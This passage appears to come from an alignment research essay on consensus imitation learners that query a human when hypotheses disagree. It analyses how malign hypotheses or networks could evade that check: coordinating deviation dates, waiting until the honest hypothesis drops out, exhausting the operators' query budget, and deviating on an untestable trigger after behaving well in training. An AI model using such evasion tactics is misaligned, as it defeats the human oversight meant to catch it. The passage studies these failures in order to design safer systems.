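Cohen's argument about pairs is stronger. If it holds, there would also be an honest hypothesis at the plant that predicts a slow drain with probability 0.7, and the malign one would lose its advantage. But the argument assumes that every well-informed malign hypothesis has an honest counterpart of similar weight. Cohen and Christiano had disagreed about something close to this when they discussed whether an honest program could use a malign program's reasoning. Demski said that Cohen's view was new to him and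 that he wasn't sure what he thought of it, and he asked for the argument in more detail. Cohen said that he had never claimed to solve the realizability problem, only to work in a setting that doesn't have it.

Kosoy thought that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning she was developing, could deal with the failure of realizability. Its hypotheses can describe only the parts of the world that the learner has the computing power to model. A hypothesis of this kind could make no predictions about butter, so it would lose no weight when butter became important to Sally. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this would work. Under a consensus rule, the learner would also have to ask Sally about butter every time, because a hypothesis that leaves her choice open can't support any particular choice.

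## Whether malign hypotheses would coordinate their timing

Suppose a consensus learner has 1,000 deterministic malign hypotheses, and each predicts the demonstrator correctly on every day except one. The learner needs ten queries to eliminate them all if they deviate in groups of a hundred on ten dates, but 1,000 queries if each deviates on a different date. So while the true hypothesis is in the consensus set, malign hypotheses cause fewer queries when they deviate together.

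If the true hypothesis isn't in the set, malign hypotheses succeed by deviating together, as in Holtman's example of the planners and the hammer. Deviating on separate dates would have protected the demonstrator even in that example, because a malign hypothesis that deviates alone contradicts the other members of the set, which still predict correctly that day. The learner then queries the demonstrator and discards the malign hypothesis.

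| | They deviate together | Each deviates on its own date |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the set | One query eliminates them all | One query for each |
| Truth not in the set | The learner takes the harmful action | One query for each member of the set, while other members still predict correctly |

If the truth is not in the set, the malign hypotheses must agree on the action as well as the date to succeed. If half of them predict that the operator of a chemical plant will open a valve and half predict that she will stop a pump, the learner asks her. In the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen pointed out that malign hypotheses with different goals must make different false predictions to have different effects. Holtman's planners agree on an action only because killing the demonstrator helps with almost any goal.

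Timing also matters when the demonstrator acts at random. At the plant's tank, a malign hypothesis that gave the slow drain a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.7 caused about two extra quick drains before it dropped out of the set. Ten such hypotheses, each starting with the same weight as the truth, still cause only about two if they all lower the probability at once, because the minimum is 0.1 whether one hypothesis gives it or ten do. If they take turns, they cause nearly twenty extra quick drains.

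### Spreading out as a public good

Many malign hypotheses are thought to contain a planner, such as Xu's simulated beings, that chooses when to deviate. Cohen expected many of these planners to choose similar dates, because some dates are much better than others for causing harm. The number of queries would then depend mainly on how many malign hypotheses deviate at other times. If 990 of the 1,000 choose among the five best dates and the other ten each choose a date of their own, the learner needs 15 queries.

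Christiano doubted that, say, 99% of smart malign hypotheses would make such an incompetent mistake. Cohen replied that it needn't be incompetence. Spreading out is a public good among malign hypotheses, since one can benefit from it without contributing. Each hypothesis that deviates on a separate date uses up a little of the demonstrator's time. If enough do this, the operators may start to consult fewer hypotheses, and a later deviation may succeed. But by then the learner has discarded the hypotheses that deviated first, so their planners would have given up better dates for a benefit that only others receive.

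Dates can spread out by accident, even though Cohen is right that a planner has no selfish reason to choose a worse date just to tire out the operators. Suppose each of the 1,000 planners picks at random from a list of equally good dates. With 100 dates, the learner needs about 100 queries. With 1,000 dates it needs about 632, and with 10,000 it needs about 952. Shared timing saves many queries only if there are far fewer exceptionally good dates than malign hypotheses, and neither Cohen nor Christiano estimated how many there would be.

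### Firms choosing where to sell

Christiano argued that selfish planners would spread out anyway. Deviating on a given date makes sense only if the learner might fail to query then. Suppose success on the best date is worth 1,000 to a planner, but the learner has a 99.99% chance of querying. The expected value of deviating is 0.1. An ordinary date worth 1, with a 50% chance of a query, has an expected value of 0.5, so the planner should choose it.

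Cohen answered that competition can destroy all the value, as when firms undercut one another until none makes a profit. Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison, because those firms have nowhere else to sell. He asked Cohen to imagine firms that can choose among many countries to sell in, with more countries than firms. He argued that they wouldn't all crowd into the most attractive countries until nobody made money there, because they could do better elsewhere.

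Cohen accepted this but didn't think it contradicted him. He had claimed only that a planner wouldn't count helping the operators as a drawback of a crowded date. He wasn't sure whether crowding makes a query more likely. If it does, a planner would have to weigh that against the date's importance.

Under the strict consensus rule, crowding deviations onto the same date doesn't make a query more likely. While the truth is in the set, a single deviation by any deterministic member is already certain to cause one. In Christiano's comparison, every country would be equally unprofitable, so a firm would have no reason to prefer an empty one. If the truth isn't in the set, crowding makes a query less likely. As Cohen said, the malign hypotheses move first and the learner responds to their disagreement, so it doesn't have to guess which dates they will choose. Christiano's comparison works if some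 disagreements go unanswered, which is why he went on to consider operators who will answer only a billion queries.

His conclusion does hold for small shifts in probability. At the tank, a planner that joins a shift already under way gains nothing, because the minimum is already 0.1, and its hypothesis still loses weight. If it waits until the shift ends, it can cause two extra quick drains. It would have to notice that a shift was under way, but a run of queries in the record would be a strong hint. Planners that all want quick drains would therefore take turns out of self-interest.

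### Who would go first?

Cohen set out the choice that a planner faces as a series of steps.

1. Judge from past observations whether α is low enough for an honest hypothesis to be in the set. If it isn't, Cohen simply assumed that the outcome would be bad.
2. If an honest hypothesis is in the set, judge whether it will drop out soon. If so, wait. Cohen assumed that this would end badly too.
3. If the honest hypothesis is there to stay, either settle for small shifts in probability or keep waiting, in the hope that others deviate first and the operators then quietly raise α.

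He compared the malign hypotheses that deviate first to soldiers on the front line who face certain death so that those behind them can win, and asked which of them would volunteer. A few planners might go early for selfish reasons, in case they had misjudged α. But the record shows when the learner queried, so after enough failed attempts the others would see that α really was low. From then on, each planner would do best to let another go first. While they all wait, the learner imitates the demonstrator correctly and none of them causes a query.

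### Cooperation between strangers

Hubinger saw no reason why such capable planners couldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen replied that each has only one chance and no causal contact with the others. If two cooperate, a third that refuses to help benefits just as much.

Some decision theories recommend cooperation without contact. For example, two programs that can predict each other's behavior may each cooperate on condition that the other would. But Cohen noted that this approach depends on that condition, and nobody can stop defectors from benefiting from a tired operator. Malign hypotheses would have to cooperate indiscriminately, which he thought was a bad move under any decision theory.

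This seems too strong. Suppose 1,000 planners reason so similarly that they will all make the same choice, while another 100 always refuse to help. After 900 wasted queries, the operators would give in, and one survivor, chosen at random, would get what it wants. If all 1,100 wait, none of them gets anything. If the 1,000 instead follow a rule that picks 900 of them at random to deviate, each has a one in ten chance of surviving and then a one in 200 chance of being chosen, or one in 2,000 overall. The 100 that refuse do better, at one in 200, but the 1,000 still do better than if they had all waited. Free riders therefore don't make cooperation irrational here, although the example requires planners that can predict one another very well.

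Hubinger replied that cooperators exist among the hypotheses whatever decision theory recommends, since anyone can write such a program down. Cohen answered that if cooperators don't arise naturally among the inhabitants of simple universes, a program needs extra code to specify them, and under a simplicity-weighted prior 20 extra bits reduce its weight about a millionfold. He made no claim about the weight of defectors, because he thought their existence was enough to spoil cooperation. In the example above, though, the number of defectors matters, and with 100,000 of them the cooperators would have almost no chance of winning.

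### Waiting for the truth to disappear

Hubinger's scenario for displacing the true hypothesis needs a different kind of cooperation, because all the malign hypotheses have to wait until the learner no longer consults the true one. He expected patient hypotheses to outcompete impatient ones. Cohen disagreed, and compared the patient hypotheses to people who leave fruit on public trees to ripen, only for others to eat it when it is almost ripe.

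A malign hypothesis gains nothing by deviating early. If it deviates while the truth is still in the set, the truth blocks it. If it deviates after the truth has left but a day before the other members, they block it by predicting correctly. Selfishness therefore gives a planner no reason to go early, so the fruit comparison doesn't fit this plan well. The difficulty is that all the members must settle on the same date and the same action without communicating.

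Any hypothesis in the set can also veto the others' plan by predicting the demonstrator correctly on the chosen day, which forces a query. A planner that would lose from the plan can use its hypothesis this way, so planners with opposed goals may protect the demonstrator from one another. Cohen later made a similar point to Demski, saying that one malign hypothesis might derail an ordinary Bayesian predictor, but derailing a consensus learner would take a supermajority of malign hypotheses aligned with each other.

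Cohen's best answer to Hubinger's plan is that a low enough α keeps the truth in the set with high probability, however well the malign hypotheses cooperate. This answer doesn't depend on their incentives. If α is too high, the malign hypotheses need only agree on when to act and what to do.

### Goals partly in common

A commenter named Ofer suggested that malign hypotheses might help one another without any clever decision theory, because their goals might overlap. A planner might prefer that another malign hypothesis takes control over a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment.

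To see how much overlap this needs, let control by the planner itself be worth 1 to it, control by another malign hypothesis be worth s, and an end to the experiment be worth h. The planner prefers the other's success if

s > 0.001 + 0.999 × h

If h is zero, s has to be only a little above 0.001. Two planners that care about mostly different things could easily meet this condition.

Cohen agreed that this was possible but expected it to be uncommon. He argued that a planner with unrelated goals would find very little of value in either a world run by people or a world run by some other malign hypothesis. In that case s and h are both close to zero, and even a 0.1% chance of control is worth more. He thought some malign hypotheses would sacrifice themselves but that their total weight would be much lower.

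Ofer's comparison also makes the sacrifice look more effective than it would be. A malign hypothesis that deviates to wear down the operators causes one query and gives nobody control. If the operators would give in only after a million queries, its contribution is tiny. But if the truth is firmly in the set, the planner has almost no chance of winning by itself, so it gives up almost nothing. Which consideration matters more depends on how much the goals overlap. Ofer asked about large neural networks trained to imitate demonstrators, while Cohen answered about agents living in simulated worlds. Networks trained on the same examples might have more similar goals than beings from unrelated universes.

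### Guarantees that don't depend on goals

The proof for deterministic hypotheses and the theorems of Cohen and colleagues make no assumptions about the hypotheses' goals, so their limits on queries hold even if all the false hypotheses follow a single plan. The arguments about public goods and markets concern how far below these limits the actual number of queries would be.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more recent method whose guarantee also doesn't depend on motives. The algorithm combines several generative models without knowing which are safe, and either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models. The safe models must overlap in what they would output. Otherwise they may have no output to agree on, just as a consensus learner can't act when two harmless hypotheses predict different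 actions.

Coordination can matter even when a guarantee limits the harm that unsafe models can do, because a common plan may bring them closer to that limit. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the same method for a group in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones, and reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models sharply weakens the method's security. The paper also argues that frequent abstention makes the method less useful.

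Hypotheses can also fail together without planning to. In the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vlad Mikulik worried that all the hypotheses in the set might make the same error, either because they were coordinating or because the method that found them was flawed. Free riding doesn't protect against a shared flaw, since no hypothesis chooses when the error happens. The true hypothesis still blocks the action if it is in the set.

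Relying on a theory of malign hypotheses' motives is therefore riskier when designers use it to set α than when they use it to estimate the number of queries. If they set α too high because they wrongly expect malign hypotheses never to agree on a date, the learner may take a catastrophic action without asking. If they keep α low but wrongly expect most malign hypotheses to share a few dates, the learner makes more queries than they planned for. With the 1,000 hypotheses above, that could mean 1,000 queries instead of ten.

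## Using up the demonstrator's time

A wasted query does no harm if the demonstrator answers it, because she does what she would have done anyway. If nobody answers, the step goes undone or somebody has to decide it another way. A malign hypothesis can choose when this happens, so if queries are limited, it may be able to do harm through them alone.

### When the queries run out

Suppose the learner at a chemical plant makes one decision a minute. It consults the true hypothesis, which describes a deterministic operator, and 5,000 malign hypotheses of the same weight. Each malign hypothesis deviates once in the coming year, and no two deviate at the same minute, so there are about 14 deviations a day. The operator has agreed to answer 1,000 queries a year. The learner uses these up in 73 days, with 4,000 malign hypotheses left. The plant's managers could respond in four ways.

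| Response | Cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the learner | The operator makes the year's other 420,000 decisions herself | She may not have time |
| Wait for next year's queries | A year's work takes just over four years | The plant may not be safe to leave idle |
| Act on the majority | No more queries | Malign hypotheses may have most of the weight |
| Raise α to 0.001 | About 1,700 more queries | The learner may no longer consult the true hypothesis |

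Stopping and waiting both preserve the consensus rule, so no malign hypothesis can open a valve. But if the managers stop using the learner, the operator has to make 420,000 decisions herself to avoid answering 4,000 queries. If they wait, the learner keeps working while its hypotheses agree, but the first disagreement halts the plant until the next 1,000 queries are available. Each batch lasts 73 days of work.

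Acting on the majority would be safe if nothing else changed, because each remaining malign hypothesis would be outvoted 4,000 to 1. But a single hypothesis with more than half of the remaining weight could open the valve by itself. Malign hypotheses also needn't fix the minutes when they deviate in advance. If the queries suddenly stop, a malign planner can infer that the rule has changed, and from then on 2,001 of the 4,001 surviving hypotheses can open the valve by deviating at the same minute.

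With α at 0.001, the learner consults 1,000 of the 4,001 survivors. If it ranks equal hypotheses in random order, the true one has about a one-in-four chance of being among them. The learner still makes about 1,700 more queries, because another hypothesis replaces each one it discards. It takes no wrong action if the malign hypotheses deviate separately, but it may take one if all 1,000 consulted hypotheses are malign and deviate together. To end all queries, the managers would have to raise α above 1/2. The learner would then follow a single hypothesis, which is almost certainly malign, and open the valve when that hypothesis deviates.

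Kosoy's margin rule also lets the learner overrule some disagreements, but the designers in her scheme set the margin from an estimate of how much weight malign hypotheses have. Managers who relax the rule because the operator is tired have learned nothing about that weight.

### The billionth-best opportunity

Christiano argued in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a limit on queries guarantees some harm. Suppose the operators will answer only a billion queries, there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, and the operators lose whatever the malign hypotheses gain. If the learner does not query at one of the billion moments when a deviation would do the most harm, a competent malign hypothesis should have deviated there. So the operators lose at least as much as they would from a deviation at the billionth most harmful moment.

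A malign hypothesis may not be able to predict whether the learner will query at a given moment, so Christiano also gave a probabilistic version of the argument. If there are two billion malign hypotheses, the chance of a query must be at most 1/2 at some of the best two billion opportunities. The expected loss is then at least half the harm from the two-billionth-best opportunity. He acknowledged that the argument wasn't fully formal, since it still lacked a proof that, with so many malign hypotheses, no single one has much influence on when the learner queries.

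How much harm this implies depends on how quickly the harm falls from one opportunity to the next. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the plant's expected loss would be at least half the harm from the 2,000th most harmful opportunity. If an open valve bursts a tank at only 50 moments in the year and otherwise spills a bucket of water, this lower bound is half a bucket. It rises to half the harm of a burst tank if an open valve would burst the tank at any minute.

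Cohen replied that deviations trigger the queries, so a planner can't deviate without causing a query unless the operators relax the rule. Christiano's argument therefore applies to operators who stay within their budget by ignoring some disagreements. It doesn't apply to a learner that never acts while its hypotheses disagree, though such a learner may have to stop working.

Cohen also thought about the budget differently, as the long-run percentage of steps at which the operators would tolerate a query rather than the total number of queries. A malign hypothesis that delays its deviation for long enough might then count as a success for the operators, even if it eventually causes a query. At the plant, 5,000 queries would be about 1% of the decisions made in one year and about 0.1% of those made in ten.

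A long-run rate is also the only kind of budget that Cohen and colleagues' first theorem can guarantee, because the theorem allows infinitely many queries but shows that they become increasingly rare. But a low yearly rate still allows many queries within a few days. If the 5,000 malign hypotheses deviated one per minute for 5,000 consecutive minutes, the operator would have to answer a query every minute for three and a half days, and the yearly rate would still be 1%. The managers therefore need enough people to answer the queries that might arrive in any short period, as well as over the year.

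### An unanswered query

If the operator is asleep when the learner queries her, the learner has to interpret her silence. Suppose pressure is rising and she would normally open a relief valve. The true hypothesis predicts that she will open it, and a malign one predicts that she will do nothing. If the learner records her silence as a decision to do nothing, it permanently discards the true hypothesis and keeps the malign one. The same would happen if she were away from her desk or the phone line failed.

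Holtman's example, in which the demonstrator is dead and every query returns a null action, is the extreme case. In the mathematics, whatever a query returns counts as the demonstrator's choice. A practical learner therefore needs to distinguish "she chose to do nothing" from "she didn't answer", and should update its weights only in the first case. This protects the true hypothesis, but the learner still can't get help from the demonstrator.

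Many learners might also need help at the same time. Christiano listed the possibility that all the aligned systems block at once among the main open problems for the approach. Suppose 10,000 plants run copies of one learner and share 20 operators, each of whom can answer one query a minute. If each copy queries about once every thousand minutes, at times unrelated to the others, about ten queries arrive each minute and the operators can keep up. But if every copy contains a malign hypothesis that deviates at noon on the same day, 10,000 queries arrive together. The operators need more than eight hours to answer them, and most of the plants stand idle for hours. The malign hypothesis needs only enough weight to be in the consensus set, and a low α makes that easier.

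If all the copies imitate the same deterministic operator and pool what they learn, her first answer eliminates the malign hypothesis in every copy, and the other 9,999 plants can restart. Sharing answers is less simple when the copies imitate different people.

Kosoy thought people could leave this problem to the AI. Instead of overseeing trillions of robots, they could start with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world. She expected it to find a better solution than people could. A single project can't overwhelm its operators by sheer numbers, but it could still stop at a bad moment.

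### Fairness

Even when the demonstrator always answers, asking her can change what happens next. Cohen and colleagues rule this out with an assumption they call fairness. Let q_k = 1 if the demonstrator chose the action at step k, and q_k = 0 if the learner did. The environment is fair if the probability of each observation depends on the actions so far and the earlier observations, but not on any of the q's. The demonstrator is fair if her choices don't depend on the q's from earlier steps.

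Their limit on queries and their result that the learner's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's don't need this assumption. Their theorems comparing whole histories under the learner with those under the demonstrator do. If the environment treats the same action differently depending on who chose it, they write, then replacing the demonstrator with the learner must change what happens, and it is unclear what imitation achieves.

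An inspector who closes any plant where software has opened a valve makes the environment unfair. A slow reply from the operator also makes it unfair. If pressure rises for ten minutes while the learner waits, opening the valve then has a different effect from opening it at once, although the action is the same. Kosoy worries that an attack might exploit the physical difference between a user's action and a machine's, which would also be a failure of fairness.

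Tiredness makes the demonstrator unfair. Suppose the operator opens the wrong valve once in 10,000 decisions when rested, but once in 100 by the fiftieth query of a night. Malign hypotheses that deviate through the night can force enough queries to make her a hundred times more likely to open it by mistake, though they can't open it themselves. The guarantee that a single step at most doubles the probability of any action doesn't prevent this, because the doubling is relative to the operator's own probability of taking that action at that moment. If one of the hypotheses correctly describes how she tires, the learner will still imitate her accurately, including her mistakes.

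Malign hypotheses can therefore do harm before the query budget runs out, by making the demonstrator's answers worse. A nightly limit on queries might protect the plant better than a yearly one, if the plant can safely wait until morning or another operator can take over.

### How few queries are enough?

Some theorems guarantee very few queries because they allow the learner to make mistakes. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Judah and others for environments that restart after T steps. An earlier method by Syed and Schapire needed a number of demonstrations proportional to T³/r to reach an error rate of r. Judah's method chooses when to ask for a demonstration, and needs a number proportional to T × log(T³/r). If T is 100 and r is 0.01, this reduces 100 million demonstrations to about 1,800, ignoring constant factors. But a malign hypothesis that deviates once in a thousand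 steps is within that error rate. The result also assumes that the true hypothesis is in a known class with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class can fit.

Another paper they cite, by Hoque and others in 2021, counts interruptions instead of queries. Its learner starts asking when its estimated error passes one threshold and keeps asking until the error falls below a lower one. This takes more queries but interrupts the demonstrator less often. At the plant, one session of 50 queries might be easier for the operator than 50 separate calls.

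In the forum debate, Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe below (1 + x) times the demonstrator's. He thought the number must grow at least as fast as 1/x, so that allowing a 1% increase would take at least ten times as many queries as allowing a 10% increase. Cohen doubted that anyone could do better. He believed his learner could meet such a limit but hadn't proved it. His closest result had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on w, which he thought was probably a weakness of the proof and not of the learner.

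### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies limited help in a setting where a single mistake can be irreparable. At each step the learner sees a situation, then either acts or asks a mentor, the demonstrator here. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities across all steps is the overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the learner's, so a regret near 1 means that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided catastrophe and the learner almost certainly won't.

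Their first theorem shows that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. The proof allows the danger to be set so that each wrong action has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. There are about 450,000 wrong actions, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

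Each section in this example needs its own query, so together the sections use up the mentor's help. Malign hypotheses do the same when they deviate one at a time, though nothing in this example is malign.

Plaut and his co-authors then show that regret and the rate of querying can both go to zero under stronger assumptions. The learner must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either this class has finite VC dimension and the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose the situations freely. The setting must also satisfy an assumption called local generalization, which says that advice about one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, if the learner is in situation x and uses what the mentor would do in situation y, its probability of avoiding catastrophe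 changes by at most

L × (the distance between x and y)

where L is a fixed number. The learner mostly follows a weighted choice among the policies. It asks the mentor at random steps, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action.

This limits the damage that a malign policy can do. If the policy proposes opening the valve, the learner opens it without asking only if it has seen the mentor do so in a similar situation. By local generalization, opening the valve then can't be much more dangerous than what the mentor would do now. So the learner's safety depends on measuring similarity correctly. If opening the valve is routine on one morning and disastrous on another, the distance measure has to place those mornings far apart, even if they differ only in the reading of a single gauge.

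If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, then apart from constants and logarithms

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million steps and one dimension, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries. With ten dimensions, they give a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 queries. The missing constants could change these figures greatly, but adding dimensions clearly increases both regret and queries. The learner must ask about enough situations to have a similar one for nearly anything it meets. Describing a chemical plant could easily take hundreds of dimensions.

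### Irreversible environments

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to a learner that must also earn reward in an environment that never resets. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. A learner that destroys the plant on the first day therefore gets no credit for doing as well as possible afterwards. As far as they know, only Kosoy and one other group had proved comparable results for reward in irreversible environments with outside help, and both assumed a finite number of states.

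In the new result, the shortfall in reward and the number of queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps and ten dimensions, the formula gives about 530,000 queries. The paper acknowledges that when n is large, this is barely better than asking at a constant rate. It suggests starting the learner with a set of recorded examples, so that it doesn't have to discover every kind of situation by asking.

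One step of the proof shows what a fixed budget buys if the learner has no test for unfamiliar situations. The learner spends an expected budget of k queries by asking at random, with probability k/T at each step. If d is the Littlestone dimension of the class, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

(T/k) × d × log k

Doubling the budget therefore roughly halves the limit on mistakes. With 1,000 queries a year at the plant, the learner queries at about one minute in 526. Queries soon expose a policy that is often wrong, but if a malign hypothesis deviates at only a single minute, the learner has about a 0.2% chance of querying then. A consensus learner would certainly query at that minute if it still had the budget and consulted the true hypothesis.

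The unfamiliarity test is meant to catch such cases, but Plaut and colleagues assume it measures distances perfectly. They compare this to a perfect detector for situations unlike those the learner has seen, which nobody knows how to build. Their theorems also assume the mentor answers every query before the learner acts, so they don't cover an operator who is asleep. The 2024 paper adds that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the system.

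The 2025 paper also raises the possibility of learning caution without a mentor, since one may not always be available. Just as someone may be more careful about food after serious food poisoning, a learner might become more cautious after accidents that fall short of catastrophe. The paper leaves this to future work. Learning from accidents would help little against a malign hypothesis that behaves perfectly until its one deviation, because there would be no smaller accident to learn from.

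## Consensus among trained networks

A learner that weighs hypotheses needs a list of every candidate rule for what a human demonstrator would do, and nobody can write out that list. In practice, designers would train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. They usually use gradient descent, which means showing the network a recorded situation, comparing its prediction with what the demonstrator did, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

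These adjustments produce one network, and so one hypothesis. With only one hypothesis there is no disagreement, so the consensus rule never triggers a query. If the network is malign, it opens the valve at the chemical plant when it deviates. Its probabilities can't replace disagreement as a reason to query, because they describe how much the operator's actions vary, not how likely the network is to be wrong about her. A malign network can assign a probability of 99% to an action she would never take.

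### Keeping the runners-up

The obvious remedy is to train 100 networks and act only when they agree. Demski objected that training and running 100 networks takes 100 times as much computing as training and running one. Cohen argued that this comparison was unfair because any method that finds the best hypothesis must already have considered many others, and a consensus learner only has to keep the runners-up.

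A learner that computes a posterior weight for every hypothesis does that work whether it then consults one hypothesis or a hundred. But gradient descent holds only one network at a time, as Demski pointed out, so the only alternative hypotheses it produces are earlier versions of the same network. The recent versions are nearly identical to the final network, and the old ones are worse at the task and would cause useless queries. Demski also cited research suggesting that if the final network has a malign structure, precursors of that structure were there from the start. The designers therefore need separate training runs that begin from different random parameters, and each run takes additional compute.

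Using separate networks also takes up the operator's time. Suppose each of 100 honest networks makes an ordinary mistake on one decision in a thousand, independently of the others. At least one is then wrong on about 9.5% of decisions. At one decision a minute, the learner makes about 50,000 queries a year, even with no malign networks. Ten networks would cause about 5,000.

These mistakes also make it harder to penalize a network for deviating. If the plant's learner discarded each network after one error, as enumeration does, it would have only one network left after about 4,200 decisions, or three days, and would make no more queries. So the designers have to tolerate some errors, which may let a malign network survive its first deviation and cause further queries.

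### What local search finds

In the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger accused Cohen of assuming the whole problem away by treating a trained network as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, which selects among networks that may have goals of their own. Hubinger withdrew the accusation but kept a narrower objection.

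Gradient descent is a local search, which moves from one network to a slightly different one. Hubinger expected designers to prefer local search however much computing power they had, because it uses that power far more efficiently than comparing every hypothesis. But local search returns the well-behaved network that is easiest to reach. If a malign network is easier to reach than an honest one, it doesn't help that some setting of the parameters would produce the honest one. A second run may find the same kind of network again, whereas the second-heaviest hypothesis in a posterior is different from the heaviest by definition.

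Cohen replied that a search good enough to produce general intelligence must consider very different hypotheses. Even to understand an ambiguous remark, a listener has to consider two readings and perhaps ask which one the speaker meant. Hubinger agreed that an intelligent system does this, but disagreed that the search that produces the system must do it too. Evolution, for example, produced scientists without doing science itself. He argued that the variety of hypotheses may exist only inside the finished network, where the consensus rule has no access to it.

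### One shared cause

Demski suggested restating the guarantee for networks. The designers would then need to know how often a training run produces a malign network, instead of assuming that an honest hypothesis is among the heaviest on a list.

If each of 100 networks is malign with probability 0.5, independently of the rest, the probability that all of them are malign is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a flaw in the training data, makes all of them malign half the time and none of them the other half. Each network is still malign with probability 0.5, but the probability that all 100 are malign rises to 0.5. In the middle column of the table, a shared cause makes every network malign 1% of the time, and the networks are otherwise independent.

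| Networks | All malign, if independent | All malign, with a 1% shared cause | All malign, if one cause decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.010 | 0.5 |

In the mixture, the first ten networks provide nearly all of the reduction in risk. Adding the other 90 lowers the risk only from 1.1% to 1%, and the learner then needs ten times as much compute.

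One honest network among the 100 is still enough to make the learner query instead of taking a bad action. Demski added that the honest network must be as capable as the malign ones. Otherwise it may be dropped from the 100 before it is needed, as an inexact honest hypothesis can be when realizability fails.

Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike. Large networks vary little between training runs, he said, and they seem to vary less as they get larger. Mikulik also worried that the networks' errors might be correlated. He pointed to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them. An alteration that fools one network often fools others trained on similar data. Mikulik still felt safer with an ensemble than with one network, but he expected it to reduce the problem, not solve it.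 Cohen agreed that the errors might be correlated and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

The designers can't easily measure the shared risk. A malign network that hasn't yet deviated looks like a good imitator, so they can't detect it by counting failures in training. Correlated mistakes also make the ensemble look better than it is, because networks that make the same mistakes disagree less often and cause fewer queries.

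### Other ways to measure doubt

Kosoy thought Hubinger had distinguished too sharply between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it learns anything a sufficiently rich prior makes plausible from a reasonable number of examples. It might then be possible to extract a measure of confidence from the algorithm, and she suggested several ways to do so in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

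- Train a population of networks from different starting points, add random noise to gradient descent, and check how well the networks agree.
- Use a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical model of very wide networks that attaches a margin of error to each prediction.
- For each prediction, train another network that makes the opposite prediction, and compare how long the two take to train or how large their parameters become.

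The last of these tries to train a dissenting network instead of relying on chance to produce one. If a malign network predicts that the operator will open the valve, the designers try to train another that fits the same records but predicts that she won't. If the second is about as easy to train as the first, the records don't settle the question and the learner should ask. But this requires an extra training run for every decision, and there is no obvious standard for "about as easy", since a large network can fit almost any single prediction along with its records.

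Hubinger granted that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but he didn't think it followed that anyone could get error bounds from it. Kosoy then proposed training a network to recognise its own doubt, using artificial environments in which mistakes do no harm. In each environment the network may predict or query. A query earns 0. If the network gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ and the correct probability is qᵢ, a prediction earns

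1 − (1 − g) × the largest value of (pᵢ + s)/(qᵢ + s)

where g and s are small positive numbers. Take g = 0.1 and s = 0.001. A perfect prediction earns 0.1, while certainty about something that can't happen loses about 900. The network breaks even when its worst overestimate is about 11%, so it should predict only when it expects to do better than that. The rule penalises the same thing that Cohen and colleagues' one-step bound limits, which is giving an action more probability than the demonstrator does.

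Hubinger answered that training on a reward doesn't guarantee a network that pursues the reward. A malign network could earn it throughout training and deviate later. Kosoy replied that designers can reduce the probability of failure to around 1/n by testing the network in n artificial environments, each for as long as they intend to use it. Reducing the risk to one in a thousand over a year at the plant would take about a thousand simulated years, which is a large but conceivable amount of computation.

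Such a test works for failures that happen at random, but Hubinger was thinking of a network that deviates only under a condition its designers can't reproduce. His example was RSA-2048, a published number far too large to factor with the computers of the time. A network that deviates only when it is given the correct factors will pass every test, because nobody can supply them. Kosoy replied that a network trained only in artificial environments couldn't tell deployment from more training, provided that the real world resembles a draw from the same distribution. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would need real data, such as text from the internet, and could use it to work out when training had ended. Kosoy concluded that he was objecting to realizability, not to deep learning. Hubinger accepted that the difficulty was with realizability as she defined it.

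Kosoy also argued that the missing disagreement must exist inside a single malign network. A network that makes a false prediction on purpose has to represent both the false answer and the fact that it is false, so some other algorithm of similar power could use the same information to abstain. Hubinger countered that an honest network may be harder to find than a malign one. Almost any simple goal gives a network a reason to behave well in training, while an honest network has to contain the whole intended goal, which may be long. Kosoy answered that the goal in her scheme, the reward above, is short.

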